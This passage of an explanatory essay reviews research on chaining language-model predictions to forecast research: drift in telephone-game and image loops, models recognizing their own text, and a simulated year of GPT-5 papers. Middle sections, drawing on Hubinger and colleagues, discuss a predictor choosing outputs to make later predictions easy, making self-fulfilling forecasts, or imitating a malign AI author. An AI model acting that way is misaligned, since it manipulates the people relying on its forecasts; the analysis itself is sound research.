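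In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared tasks that, unlike translation, have no single right answer and that leave a model more or less freedom. They started with 20 texts by people, including scientific abstracts, and passed each one through 50 rounds in which a model had to rephrase the previous text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran this five times for each text with each of six models, and tracked the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity.

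To find out where the texts were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property after 50 rounds from its value at the start:

final value = *a* + *s* × starting value

If *s* is 1 and *a* is 0, the chain preserves the property. If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same value. If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeated runs approach the value *a* ÷ (1 − *s*). Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − *s*. For example, if *a* is 800 characters and *s* is 0.2, a text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 1,200 after 50 rounds and 1,040 after 100, approaching 1,000.

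They found such an attractor for every model, task and property. It was strongest when models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Of the three tasks, continuing is the closest to a chain of predictions. Toxicity fell to almost nothing within a few rounds, while length resisted change the longest in some conditions and moved in opposite directions for different models. The first round often predicted the outcome poorly. When taking inspiration, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine rounds Llama's was much less toxic.

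The two models with the weakest attraction were Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two Llama models, and GPT-4o mini, the newest of the six. This suggests that better models may drift less, but six models are too few to establish it, and every model in either study dates from 2024 or earlier. The study also measured only surface properties, and two texts can have the same length and tone but be about completely different things.

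### Conversations and pictures

The subject of a conversation can also drift when models respond to each other's outputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no task to complete. Nearly all of them turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. By about 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity and gratitude, often with Sanskrit words and emoji, and some ended in near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

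The result is more relevant to a chain of reviews than the telephone games are, because each copy had the entire conversation in its prompt. The conversation still went off topic. However, the models were assistants with a trained character, and their instructions gave them no topic. Two copies told to write yearly reviews of lie detection would have a much stronger reason to stay on the subject.

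In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) built a loop from a model that draws pictures and a model that describes them. Each description became the prompt for the next picture. They began with 100 scene descriptions, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and ran each for 100 rounds at seven temperatures. One run started with a prime minister working on a fragile peace deal. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that by round 34 the picture showed a classical library. By round 100 it showed a luxurious sitting room with red sofas.

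All 700 runs ended in pictures the researchers call "visual elevator music", which they sorted into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. Higher temperatures made the pictures change more from one round to the next but led to the same groups. The researchers also tried 16 combinations of other models, and the loops again settled on a few common scenes. The choice of describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of drawing model accounted for almost none of it.

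The number 12 depends on the sorting method, which found between 14 and 20 groups when applied to one temperature at a time. The set-up also encouraged convergence. The describing model could use at most 50 words, so each round lost most of the picture, and it had instructions to be "vivid" and "artistic", which may partly explain the storms and cathedrals. Still, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a similar loss of unglamorous subjects. In loops that started from photographs of toilets, fewer than 40% of the pictures from the tenth round onwards still showed a toilet. Fire hydrants disappeared in the same way, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not.

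Most of the change happens early. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, a January 2026 study of the same kind of loop, found that consecutive pictures were already very similar from the second round on, so its main experiments used only one round. But when Hintze and colleagues ran some loops for 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes stayed the same for hundreds of rounds and then suddenly switched to another stock scene.

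Text may also change abruptly. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) offers a mathematical model of answers that begin well and turn misleading partway through. In their model, different kinds of continuation compete inside the network, and successive layers amplify the difference between them. Their formula correctly predicted the type of shift in 94% of the clear cases across six models, though Johnson and Huo call the picture extremely simplified. If something like it holds for longer documents, several good reviews in a row would be weak evidence that the next one will be good.

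### Where chains end up

Details can change unpredictably while the theme stays much the same. In the story about the lorry, nobody could have guessed that the driver would be replaced by a car and that an explosion would be added. But after 100 rounds it was still a short news item about a road accident, though a more ordinary accident than a lorry shedding its slabs. Where models had more freedom, the themes changed too, towards whatever the model produces most readily. The theory of convergence to the prior predicts roughly this for loops that keep only the last output.

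Chains that keep their full history can get stuck in another way, because their errors stay in the prompt. The tendency that He and colleagues measured would make the model keep its early guesses, right or wrong, while its style and conclusions became increasingly standard. By the eighth round, every review might report encouraging progress on the same detector and call for more research.

None of these experiments tested a strong current model on forecasting research from a prompt full of real papers, so such a chain might stay on course for longer. But the results don't suggest that small steps alone will lead a model to anything new, since most of the loops that ran without human intervention produced increasingly generic output.

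A team can counter this by selecting surprising outputs, but this makes errors a bigger problem. Suppose that 2% of candidate reviews contain a striking but mistaken claim, and 0.5% contain a striking claim that is a real insight. If the team keeps only reviews with striking claims, 80% of what it keeps is mistaken, and each mistake goes into the prompt for the next round.

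## When the predictor recognizes text it wrote itself

Mistakes in a predicted review can also reveal its source. If the predictor infers that it wrote the text in its prompt, the correct prediction is whatever it would write next. A third review reporting that the lie detector works would then be a correct prediction, but so would a review reporting that it failed, or unrelated text such as a recipe. Hubinger and colleagues point out that essentially any output becomes a valid prediction, which makes it very hard to guarantee anything about what the model will produce.

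It matters a great deal how certain the predictor is. Let *s* be the probability it gives to being the author, *h* its forecast of what human researchers would write next, and *q* the forecast it outputs. If it is the author, the next text will follow *q* itself. A consistent forecast therefore satisfies

*q* = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

Subtracting *s* × *q* from both sides leaves (1 − *s*) × *q* = (1 − *s*) × *h*. If *s* is even slightly below 1, the only solution is *q* = *h*, and the model should write what human researchers would write. If *s* is exactly 1, both sides are zero and every forecast is a solution.

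A little doubt is therefore enough for a predictor that only has to be consistent. But suppose the model picks the forecast that will score best, taking its own influence into account. Suppose also that human researchers are equally likely to report a fix or a failure, and that the score, as in training, is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what appears. When *s* is at most one half, the best forecast is 50% for each. Above one half, the model scores better by favoring one outcome, because its forecast helps make that outcome appear. When *s* is 0.9, the best forecast gives one outcome about 99%, and the score is the same whichever outcome it favors.

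### Generating and detecting

Bayes' rule updates the odds that the model wrote a page by multiplying them by the probability that the model would write that page, divided by the probability that the page would appear in the real world. For an exact predictor, the two probabilities are equal, so the page is no evidence of whether the model wrote it. But small inaccuracies compound over many tokens. If each token is typically 1% more probable under the model than in the world, a 1,000-token review multiplies the odds by about 21,000.

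A model that can detect these differences can't always use that ability to write more realistic text, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. On a smaller scale, it takes a while to find the two primes that multiply to 8,633, but only seconds to check that 89 × 97 is the answer. A predictor that has to continue a document listing the factors of RSA-2048 must write some digits, which will almost certainly be wrong. Once those digits are in the prompt, the model can multiply the supposed factors and find that they don't give RSA-2048, an error that a genuine document is unlikely to contain.

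A research review can contain similar clues. Suppose the predicted 2027 review reports that a detector was right in 84% of 40 trials. That is impossible, since 33 correct answers would be 82.5% and 34 would be 85%. The summary at the top of the review may also not match the body, because a model writes the summary before it has produced any results, while a human author usually knows the results first. Human authors make such mistakes too, so a single mistake is weak evidence that a model wrote the text, but a long chain of predictions could contain many.

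For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues think detection is probably easier than generation, though they note the opposite may hold for some classes of problems.

### What the predictor may infer

A predictor given an odd-looking prompt could infer that the text is a prompt, that an AI wrote it, or that the predictor itself wrote it. Each inference leads to a different continuation.

If the model infers that its input is a prompt, it continues with more prompt text. In the third round of the lie-detection chain, that might be another made-up document or an instruction instead of a serious attempt at research. The model could make this inference even if people wrote every word, because fifty real papers followed by a heading dated three years ahead is a strange document.

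If the model infers that an AI wrote the reviews, it predicts what that AI would write next. That prediction can still be right or wrong, because the other AI has its own habits and abilities. If the supposed author is a harmless assistant, the team might get a bland but usable review. The worst case is a malign AI author, which becomes more likely as the prompt becomes less probable.

If the model infers that it wrote the reviews itself, it has no independent author to predict.

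A remedy for one of these inferences may not prevent the others. For example, if a human editor completely rewrites a predicted review, the result may pass as human writing but still look like part of a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix models that predict longer prompts or their own text, because such models would be useless to customers. They are more worried about models that predict AIs in general, or that take account of how their predictions affect the world, because there may be no commercial pressure to fix these.

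### Making later predictions easy

If a predictor takes into account that its output will become its next input, it could choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. For example, the 2027 review might report that funders lost interest and all work on lie detectors stopped. That is unlikely, but it would make the 2028 and 2029 reviews very easy to predict.

Writing simple reviews to make later predictions easier seems to require a model that plans ahead, but Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume one that makes each prediction as accurate as it can, regardless of the others. They note that even such a model might write simple reviews if it were uncertain which step of the chain it was on, or if it cooperated with other runs of itself. That policy would then help the model at whichever step it was on.

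Pre-training doesn't reward a model for choosing predictions for their effect on later text, because its predictions never affect the text it learns from. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pre-training doesn't discourage this either. Reinforcement learning may give the model a reason to do it, since an early sentence in a long answer can affect whether the final result earns a reward.

A prediction can also come true because people act on it. In one example they give, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, its users sell their shares, and the market falls. If several predictions would each come true once announced, a model that searches for one of them may favour stable, predictable outcomes. They warn that such outcomes are not generally good, because people are easier to predict when they are dead.

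In the lie-detection example, a 2027 review that names one detector as the most promising could persuade real researchers to work on it. The effect is more direct inside the chain, because every later review builds on that claim and no real event can contradict it.

Under one proposed safeguard, people commit to ignoring the predictor's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. The user then conditions on that result, so the model predicts a world in which nobody acts on its answer. This doesn't protect the next step of a chain, because that step uses the output anyway.

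Imitative amplification, a proposed way to train AI on questions too hard for one person, has the same problem. A person splits a question into parts, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developer trains the model to imitate the combined answer, then repeats the process with the improved model. Like any training on a model's own outputs, this makes the model more likely to predict what an AI, particularly itself, would write.

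Hubinger and colleagues think this may be manageable. If a model correctly guesses where the training will end up and gives that answer early, it only speeds up the training. But this requires the training to have a single end point. If each question is split into strictly simpler ones, the splitting eventually reaches questions that a person can answer alone, and those answers determine all the others. If instead each copy passes the same question on to another copy, no person ever answers it, and any answer that all the copies share is stable, so the early models' guesses decide the result. The argument also fails if a model at any stage starts predicting a malign AI that is pretending to take part, because later models would be predicting that AI too.

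### Early signs

In 2023, the evidence that models notice AI writing was anecdotal. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short article headed "The future of AI", which ended with a line crediting an AI writer. When they put the author line at the start instead, the model filled in the name Sophia.

The finished article may have contained signs of an AI author, or such a line may come at the end of an article only when the author is an AI. The model's training as an assistant may also have made it more likely to call itself an AI. When the researchers later tried to reproduce the outputs, they got different ones. In any case, the example shows a model attributing text to an AI, which is not the same as recognizing the text as its own.

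Some people who experiment with base models report that the larger ones can detect when they are generating text. They think generated text becomes less like anything in the training data until the model can distinguish the two. The closest match in the training data may then be other AI output, so the model continues in that style, perhaps with remarks about being a computer program. This mechanism is plausible, but the controlled tests of base models have so far been negative.

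### Chat models and base models

One of those tests used the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, had each version summarize articles and continue passages that people had written. They then showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. A comparison counted as a success when the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a person's text on the same material, so guessing would score 50%.

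| Type of text | Chat version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and facts drawn from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of passages by people | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat version beat chance on every type of text except the Wikipedia ones, while the base version didn't beat chance on any type. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat version probably learned during post-training what its own writing is like.

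The model was much worse at telling its own texts from those of other AI models. When shown two texts side by side, it could often pick its own, but most of this ability disappeared once the researchers cut all the texts to the same length. It also wasn't just choosing the text it found more predictable, although doing so would usually have worked better.

These tests require the model to answer a question, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided this by measuring entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, while it read answers to the same 20 prompts by five chat models from different developers. Each chat model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, entropy was about the same whether the chat version of Llama or another model had written the text.

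The difference was near zero in chat models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in those with about 70 billion. The researchers also tested OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The effect was essentially absent after pre-training. It appeared after training on sample answers, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Preference training extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning made it larger.

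This experiment comes closest to showing that a model's own text changes what the model writes next. A 0.3-nat drop in entropy leaves the model with about a quarter fewer effective options for each token, so a chain that runs on an assistant may produce a narrower range of futures. The pattern resembles the earlier calculation, in which a predictor that assigns a fairly high probability to having written the text scores best by committing to one outcome.

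This narrowing may have a simpler cause than self-recognition, though. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that an unsurprising token makes a model more certain about the next one, and few tokens in a model's own text are surprising to it. Even the base version became steadily more certain as it generated text at low temperatures. A team that lowers the temperature to keep its reviews coherent could therefore get the same narrowing without self-recognition.

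The base models in both studies are well behind today's best models, and the effect in chat models grew with size. Still, base models most closely resemble the pure predictors of the 2023 theory, and they show no sign of recognizing their own text.

### Ten models that could not find themselves

Assistants can also fail badly at this. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each of which wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. When the models had to choose each text's author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. When they only had to say whether they had written a text, their average accuracy was 82% for the short texts and 72% for the long ones, below the 90% a model would have scored by always answering "no".

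For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses from the list named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. The guessing models' reasoning associated good writing with those names. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

That mistake may be a common obstacle to self-recognition. A model's pre-training data ends before the model exists, so it contains no descriptions or samples of the model's writing. A predictor might detect that an AI probably wrote a review but still have nothing to connect the review to itself.

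### Words put into a model's mouth

Several studies have tested the reverse ability, which is noticing text the model did not write. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, one model wrote a story, a second altered part of it, and the first had to find the altered part. Across 36,000 stories, six leading models did better than chance, but the results varied widely between pairs of models. Changes were harder to find in longer stories and near the beginning or end. A prompt with fifty papers and several reviews is far longer than a typical story, so recognition may be harder there too.

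*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) describes experiments on how a model judges whether it meant to say something. The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". They then asked whether it had meant to say that, and the model usually said it was an accident.

In some runs, the researchers added the pattern that represents bread to the network's internal activity before the forced answer. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect, so the model must have been using a record of its earlier internal state. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

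If a predictor checks text in this way, the date on an output may matter, though nobody has tested this. In a forward-dated chain, each review follows the same papers and heading as when the model wrote it, so it would probably match the model's prediction. An imported review has a new date and may be in a different place, which could weaken the match.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's answer or reasoning. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of these insertions as text it hadn't written, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful instructions, it recognized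 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Whether a model noticed inserted text had little to do with whether the model went along with it. When the text was inserted in its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference about half the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. The models also seldom mentioned insertions without being asked. In a separate test of 14 models with altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the alterations unprompted.

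### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers set up the task. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and programming problems, and varied how they presented the texts. Models generally did better when they could compare two texts than when they saw only one. They also did better when the text was part of a user's message than when it appeared as their own earlier answer.

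Models often identified the better text as their own. When choosing between two texts, how often a model picked its own as the one it wrote closely tracked how often it picked its own as the better one. Models were therefore nearly perfect at identifying their own text when the other came from a much weaker model, and worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Quality doesn't fully explain the results, because when the other model was equally strong, 21 of 23 models still had an estimated accuracy above chance at comparing two texts in a user's message. In the hardest format, which presented a single text as the model's own answer, only 8 of 12 did, and all 12 were within five percentage points of chance.

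This explains much of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Ackerman and Panickssery compared a chat model's writing with human writing, and the two are easy to tell apart. Bai and colleagues asked models to pick the author from ten similar candidates, and the models favored candidates with strong reputations.

Asking a model whether it wrote a text may also reveal little about how it processes that text when it isn't asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B whether somebody else had written the start of its response, and traced the mechanism behind its judgement. This mechanism was different from the one that links surprise to certainty. A model could therefore answer that it did not write a review and still continue the review differently because it did write it.

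In a chain, the model would have to recognize a long review as its own among real papers, without being asked. No experiment has tested this, but results are generally weakest in the closest conditions. On present evidence, a base model probably won't infer that it wrote its prompt, while an assistant might respond to its own text without mentioning that it wrote it. Neither is anywhere near certain enough of its authorship for every output to become valid.

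### Disguise

The most direct remedy is to make predicted documents look real. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a second model to tell real documents from generated ones, then using only the documents it classifies as real. This works only if the second model is at least as good as the predictor at detecting generated text. The team could also leave out details that are hard to fake. For example, a review could report that colleagues had checked the factors of a large number without listing them, though the missing factors might look suspicious.

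Small traces can also reveal a document's origin. In one test by Wang and colleagues, their software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's answers. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence about the author, and removing them substantially changed its judgements. A program that assembles the prompts for a chain could easily leave similar traces.

Having another model paraphrase each review solves only part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the text they inserted, Anthropic's models became much more likely to recognize that it wasn't their own. Paraphrasing would therefore help a team that wants to keep the predictor from inferring that it wrote the reviews. But the reviews would still be AI writing, and the predictor might continue them as AI writing. Paraphrasing also leaves impossible percentages in place, and each rewrite can lose facts, as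 in the telephone experiments.

### Genuine dates and sources

Labelling training text with its true date and web address would help against all three inferences, because the model would learn to rely on the labels. Hubinger and colleagues add that developers should commit as visibly as possible to never mislabelling anything in training. A user could then put a false label on a predicted review, and the model should accept the label if it has learned to predict only what its training data would contain.

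They propose inserting the labels at random points in the training text. A user could then type the opening of a label after any passage and let the model fill in the date and address. In a chain, this would also test whether the model takes its own earlier output for real text. If it fills in a journal's address and December 2027 after the first review, it is treating the review as real, whereas the address of a collection of AI outputs would show that it is not.

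Labels such as a date and address are weaker evidence of human authorship than they used to be. Even when accurate, they show only when and where a page appeared, and many genuine pages now contain AI writing.

### Training the model to treat any input as real

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any disguise will work reliably, because some facts will always be easier to check than to fake. They have more hope for a model that recognizes a review as its own and still predicts what would follow if the review were real. They think a model could plausibly learn this, but whether it does depends on how it generalizes from its training, which nobody knows how to control well.

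Recent results suggest that training can easily change which text a model treats as its own. St. Amand and colleagues used a few hundred examples to train small models to recognize their own text, and this ability mostly carried over to other formats and subjects. They also trained one of OpenAI's open models to identify text by Qwen, a Chinese model, as its own. After this training, the model ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher when acting as a judge.

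Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B that controls its claims of authorship. By adding or subtracting this direction while the model read a text, they could make it more or less likely to claim the text as its own. A team that can modify its predictor's network might also be able to use this method to make the predictor treat every review in its prompt as somebody else's.

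Neither method has been tried on a chain, and both might change only the model's answers about authorship. If a separate mechanism makes the model more certain when it processes its own text, that effect could remain after the model has learned to answer "not me".

A model that treats every input as real also treats its own mistakes as real. If it recognized the 2028 review as a guess, it could give the reported fix less weight when writing about 2029. The team would avoid some false results, but the chain would make less progress because each review would build less on the one before.

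## Chains that have been run on research and world events

The closest published test of a chain of predicted research is a simulated year of AI papers in *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 wrote papers for each day of the year, and each day's papers joined the literature that later ones could build on.

### A simulated year of AI papers

The researchers collected about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, along with earlier papers by the same authors and the work those papers had drawn on most. The simulation starts on October 1, 2024, and uses only papers from before that date. GPT-5's training data ends on September 30, 2024, so the model couldn't have learned about the following year's papers in training.

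Each simulated day follows the same steps:

1. Draw the number of papers for the day from the previous year's daily counts. The average is about 250.
2. For each paper, draw the size of the team and the number of key references.
3. Pick a first author at random, then fill the team with researchers whose recent papers are similar. Some members are newcomers with no earlier papers.
4. Choose as references the existing papers that most resemble the team's recent work.
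5. Give GPT-5 the titles and abstracts of those references and have it write a title and abstract for the new paper.
6. At the end of the day, add all the new papers to the literature.

This chain is forward-dated and has no selection, because every paper keeps its simulated date and stays in the literature. Each prompt to GPT-5 contains only the new paper's key references, typically about three, rather than the whole history. The researchers ran the full year six times, which took about half a million calls to GPT-5.

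### Diversity and novelty

Even an accurate predictor samples futures that don't happen, so few of these papers could be expected to match a real one. But a year of well-sampled papers should be about as varied as a year of real ones. Ajith and colleagues therefore compared the simulated literature as a whole with the real literature.

To measure diversity, the researchers took 100 generated papers from each month, found the ten most similar papers from the same month for each one, and scored how similar they were. Closer neighbours meant lower diversity. They measured novelty the same way but looked for neighbours among earlier papers. In one version they searched all earlier papers, including generated ones, and in the other they searched only the literature from before October 2024. Close neighbours are easier to find in a larger collection, so the researchers used collections of matching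 size when they did the same for real papers.

The generated papers were consistently less diverse than real papers from the same period. They also became less novel over the year if the comparison included earlier generated papers, but this decline largely disappeared if it included only the original literature.

Suppose that in October GPT-5 writes an abstract about a new kind of lie detector, and in March it writes another much like it. Both are equally far from anything published before October 2024, so they are equally novel against the original literature. But the March abstract is less novel against the growing literature, because that now includes the October one. Something like this happened on a large scale in the simulation, which increasingly repeated its own earlier papers but didn't return to the research of 2024.

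The flat result is also discouraging for anyone hoping to reach distant research in small steps. If each month's papers built on the previous month's and went beyond them, one might expect their distance from the original literature to grow. It didn't noticeably grow, although a year may be too short to see a change.

The researchers trace the lack of diversity mainly to GPT-5's writing, because the simulated teams and reference lists were more varied than real ones. A single model wrote around 90,000 papers in each run, whereas more than 100,000 people wrote the real ones, so some sameness was likely even without feedback. The decline in novelty looks more like an effect of the chain. The simulation started with more than 370,000 real papers, which still outnumbered the generated ones by about four to one at the end of the year, so a chain can start repeating itself long before its own output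 makes up most of the record. GPT-5 may also have responded differently to abstracts it had written itself, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the other causes.

One statistic gave the false impression that the simulation was becoming more realistic. In real research, a paper's key references often cite each other. The simulated papers had too few such links at first, but the number rose towards the real level as the year went on. This rise came from the simulation's own oddities. A generated paper would connect two unrelated papers by citing both, and a later paper that cited all three would then count as having linked references. A team that judges a long chain by one summary figure could easily mistake such a rise for an improvement.

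### How accurate one link is

Ajith and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on single papers. They gave it a real paper's key references and had it predict the title and abstract. A language model then scored the prediction's similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10, where 10 means a paraphrase. These scores agreed with human experts' rankings nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other.

GPT-5 scored 5.64 on average, and 5.86 when it could also search the earlier literature with tools, at about three times the cost. A random paper from the same broad category scored 1.27, while one of the real paper's references scored 4.31. GPT-5's prediction therefore scored only 1.3 points higher than a paper already in its prompt. The examples that define the scale give such a reference a 1, so the judge was also more lenient than it should have been.

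GPT-5 itself was the judge, and models tend to rate their own text highly. The researchers repeated the scoring with Claude Opus 4.5 on a sample of 1,000 papers. GPT-5's lead over a copied reference fell from about 1.4 points to 0.6, but the ranking of the models changed little.

Some predictions were very good. A real paper from September 2025 describes a direction in a language model's internal activity that marks questions the given text can't answer. Given six references, GPT-5 with tools predicted an abstract with the same central idea and scored 9. The predicted abstract also claimed that the method carried over to other datasets and that steering the model along this direction made it decline to answer. The real paper reports similar results, but GPT-5 had run no experiments. Given the same references, the older GPT-4o proposed a general framework for handling questions with false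 assumptions and scored 4.

The references are a large hint because they show which earlier ideas the new paper will combine, but in the year-long simulation the program had to guess them. When the researchers tested that method on real teams, with as many guesses as there were items to find, it found only about 5% of a paper's key references and 18% of co-authors. A complete step in the chain, from choosing the team to writing the abstract, is therefore much less likely to closely match a particular real paper than the score of 5.64 suggests.

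The methods were also weakest at predicting new developments. All the standard methods almost completely failed to predict first-time collaborators, and most did poorly on references that a team had never cited before. Simple forecasts of which topics would grow or shrink over the year explained less than a fifth of the variation. However, GPT-5 predicted papers that later became highly cited about as well as it predicted obscure ones.

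The simulation leaves much of the case for chains untested. GPT-5 wrote only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't draw on the details of earlier methods or failed experiments when it wrote later papers. There was no selection, and nobody checked whether the ideas would work. Agents that ran experiments between papers might have done that. Ajith and colleagues also didn't measure whether the papers resembled real ones less in the twelfth month than in the first. Newer models might do better, but GPT-5.2 scored 5.60 on the single-paper test, no higher than GPT-5.

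### Forecasting a field instead of a paper

Matching one particular paper is a strict test, since a good idea may appear in a different paper. In September 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues tried a looser test in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* They gave a model a field's recent papers and had it propose up to five ideas, then checked whether any paper from roughly the next four months matched. They did this for 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly dates, or 624 times for each model and method.

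For each idea, a program found the ten most similar later papers. GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each paper matched the idea's problem and method, and how specifically it carried out the central idea. Each paper could count towards only one idea. The table shows results for two ways of presenting the history. The forecasting model either reads up to 20 recent abstracts, or first condenses up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph and forecasts from that paragraph alone.

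| Model | Abstracts: at least one idea matched | Abstracts: share of the five ideas matched | Summary: at least one idea matched | Summary: share of the five ideas matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 15% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 17% | 95% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62% | 20% | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23% | 6% | 53% | 17% |

A small open model's 95% success rate may overstate its forecasting ability, because each forecast had an average of 313 later papers to match, and a vague idea will match more of them. GPT-4.1-mini rated the generality of the ideas without seeing any later papers. Ideas from summaries scored about 6.5 out of 12 for the Qwen2.5 models and 3.6 for GPT-4.1. Across the models and methods rated this way, the broadest ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of Qwen2.5's lead came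 from breadth. The models may also have seen some of the later papers in training.

People also find it hard to match papers to ideas. In an earlier study by the same group, eight annotators judged whether papers matched ideas, and their agreement was only 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Summaries did better than abstracts with every model, which suggests that a chain might not need every earlier document in full. But the summaries also drew on more papers and used an extra model call, so condensing may not be what helped. A chain also needs specific forecasts. A prediction that researchers will "improve the robustness of lie detectors" is almost sure to come true but gives the next round very little to build on. Li and colleagues tested only single steps and fed none of the forecasts back.

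### Scenarios written year by year

People have run longer chains than this by acting as the predictor themselves. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021 by taking each finished year as given and repeatedly asking what would really happen next. He had to invent many details, and he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. At several points he kept a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a more likely one. He contrasts this method with ordinary fiction, where an author often starts from the ending and arranges events to reach it.

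In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the results of Kokotajlo's forecast with him. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo started from models that predict text and repeatedly looked for the obvious next step. He predicted that developers would train the models to write useful text, then have them write notes to themselves before answering, and then have several AIs call on each other and review each other's work. Developers later built chatbots, models that reason step by step, and agents, roughly in that order.

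Working in steps also led Kokotajlo to questions he wouldn't otherwise have asked. He told Collier that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings once he had reached that part of the story. Small steps can help a person, though they wouldn't help an exact predictor, and a language model may be more like a person in this respect.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores the scenario's predictions for its first three years. The last column gives two points for a fully correct prediction and one for a near miss or an ambiguous case.

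| Year | Predictions | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |

Accuracy fell each year, as expected if errors grow with distance, but the samples are small. If predictions for 2022 and 2024 were equally likely to be fully right, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of 2022 about one time in nine. The grader spent roughly an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and revised several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario. All the wrong predictions were at least moderately speculative, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the later years contained bolder claims.

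One of the failures shows an error spreading from year to year. In the scenario, AI propaganda surges from 2024 and drives political groups apart, until liberals and conservatives use largely separate online services by 2026. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about the surge, and the separation that depended on it didn't happen.

Another error affected later steps much less. Kokotajlo expected developers to create agents by training language models on games, including the negotiation board game Diplomacy. They mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead, but capable agents still arrived at about the time he had predicted. Later parts of the story depended on agents existing, not on how developers had trained them, whereas the online split depended directly on the propaganda. How far an error spreads therefore depends on which details later steps rely on,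 and a fixed error rate per step doesn't capture this.

Some events came much earlier than in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's later co-authors, points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and that AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025. The 2025 grader also found that the scenario underestimated what AI would be able to do. However, the scenario had new chip factories opening too soon.

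The grading stops at 2024. In the interview, Kokotajlo counts the arrival of AI assistants in 2026 as a success, but says he underestimated how many people would be using chatbots. The scenario is well known partly because it turned out well, and readers have probably forgotten less accurate ones from the same period. A single success is limited evidence for the method, especially when the author had unusually good judgement about the subject.

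### How *AI 2027* has fared

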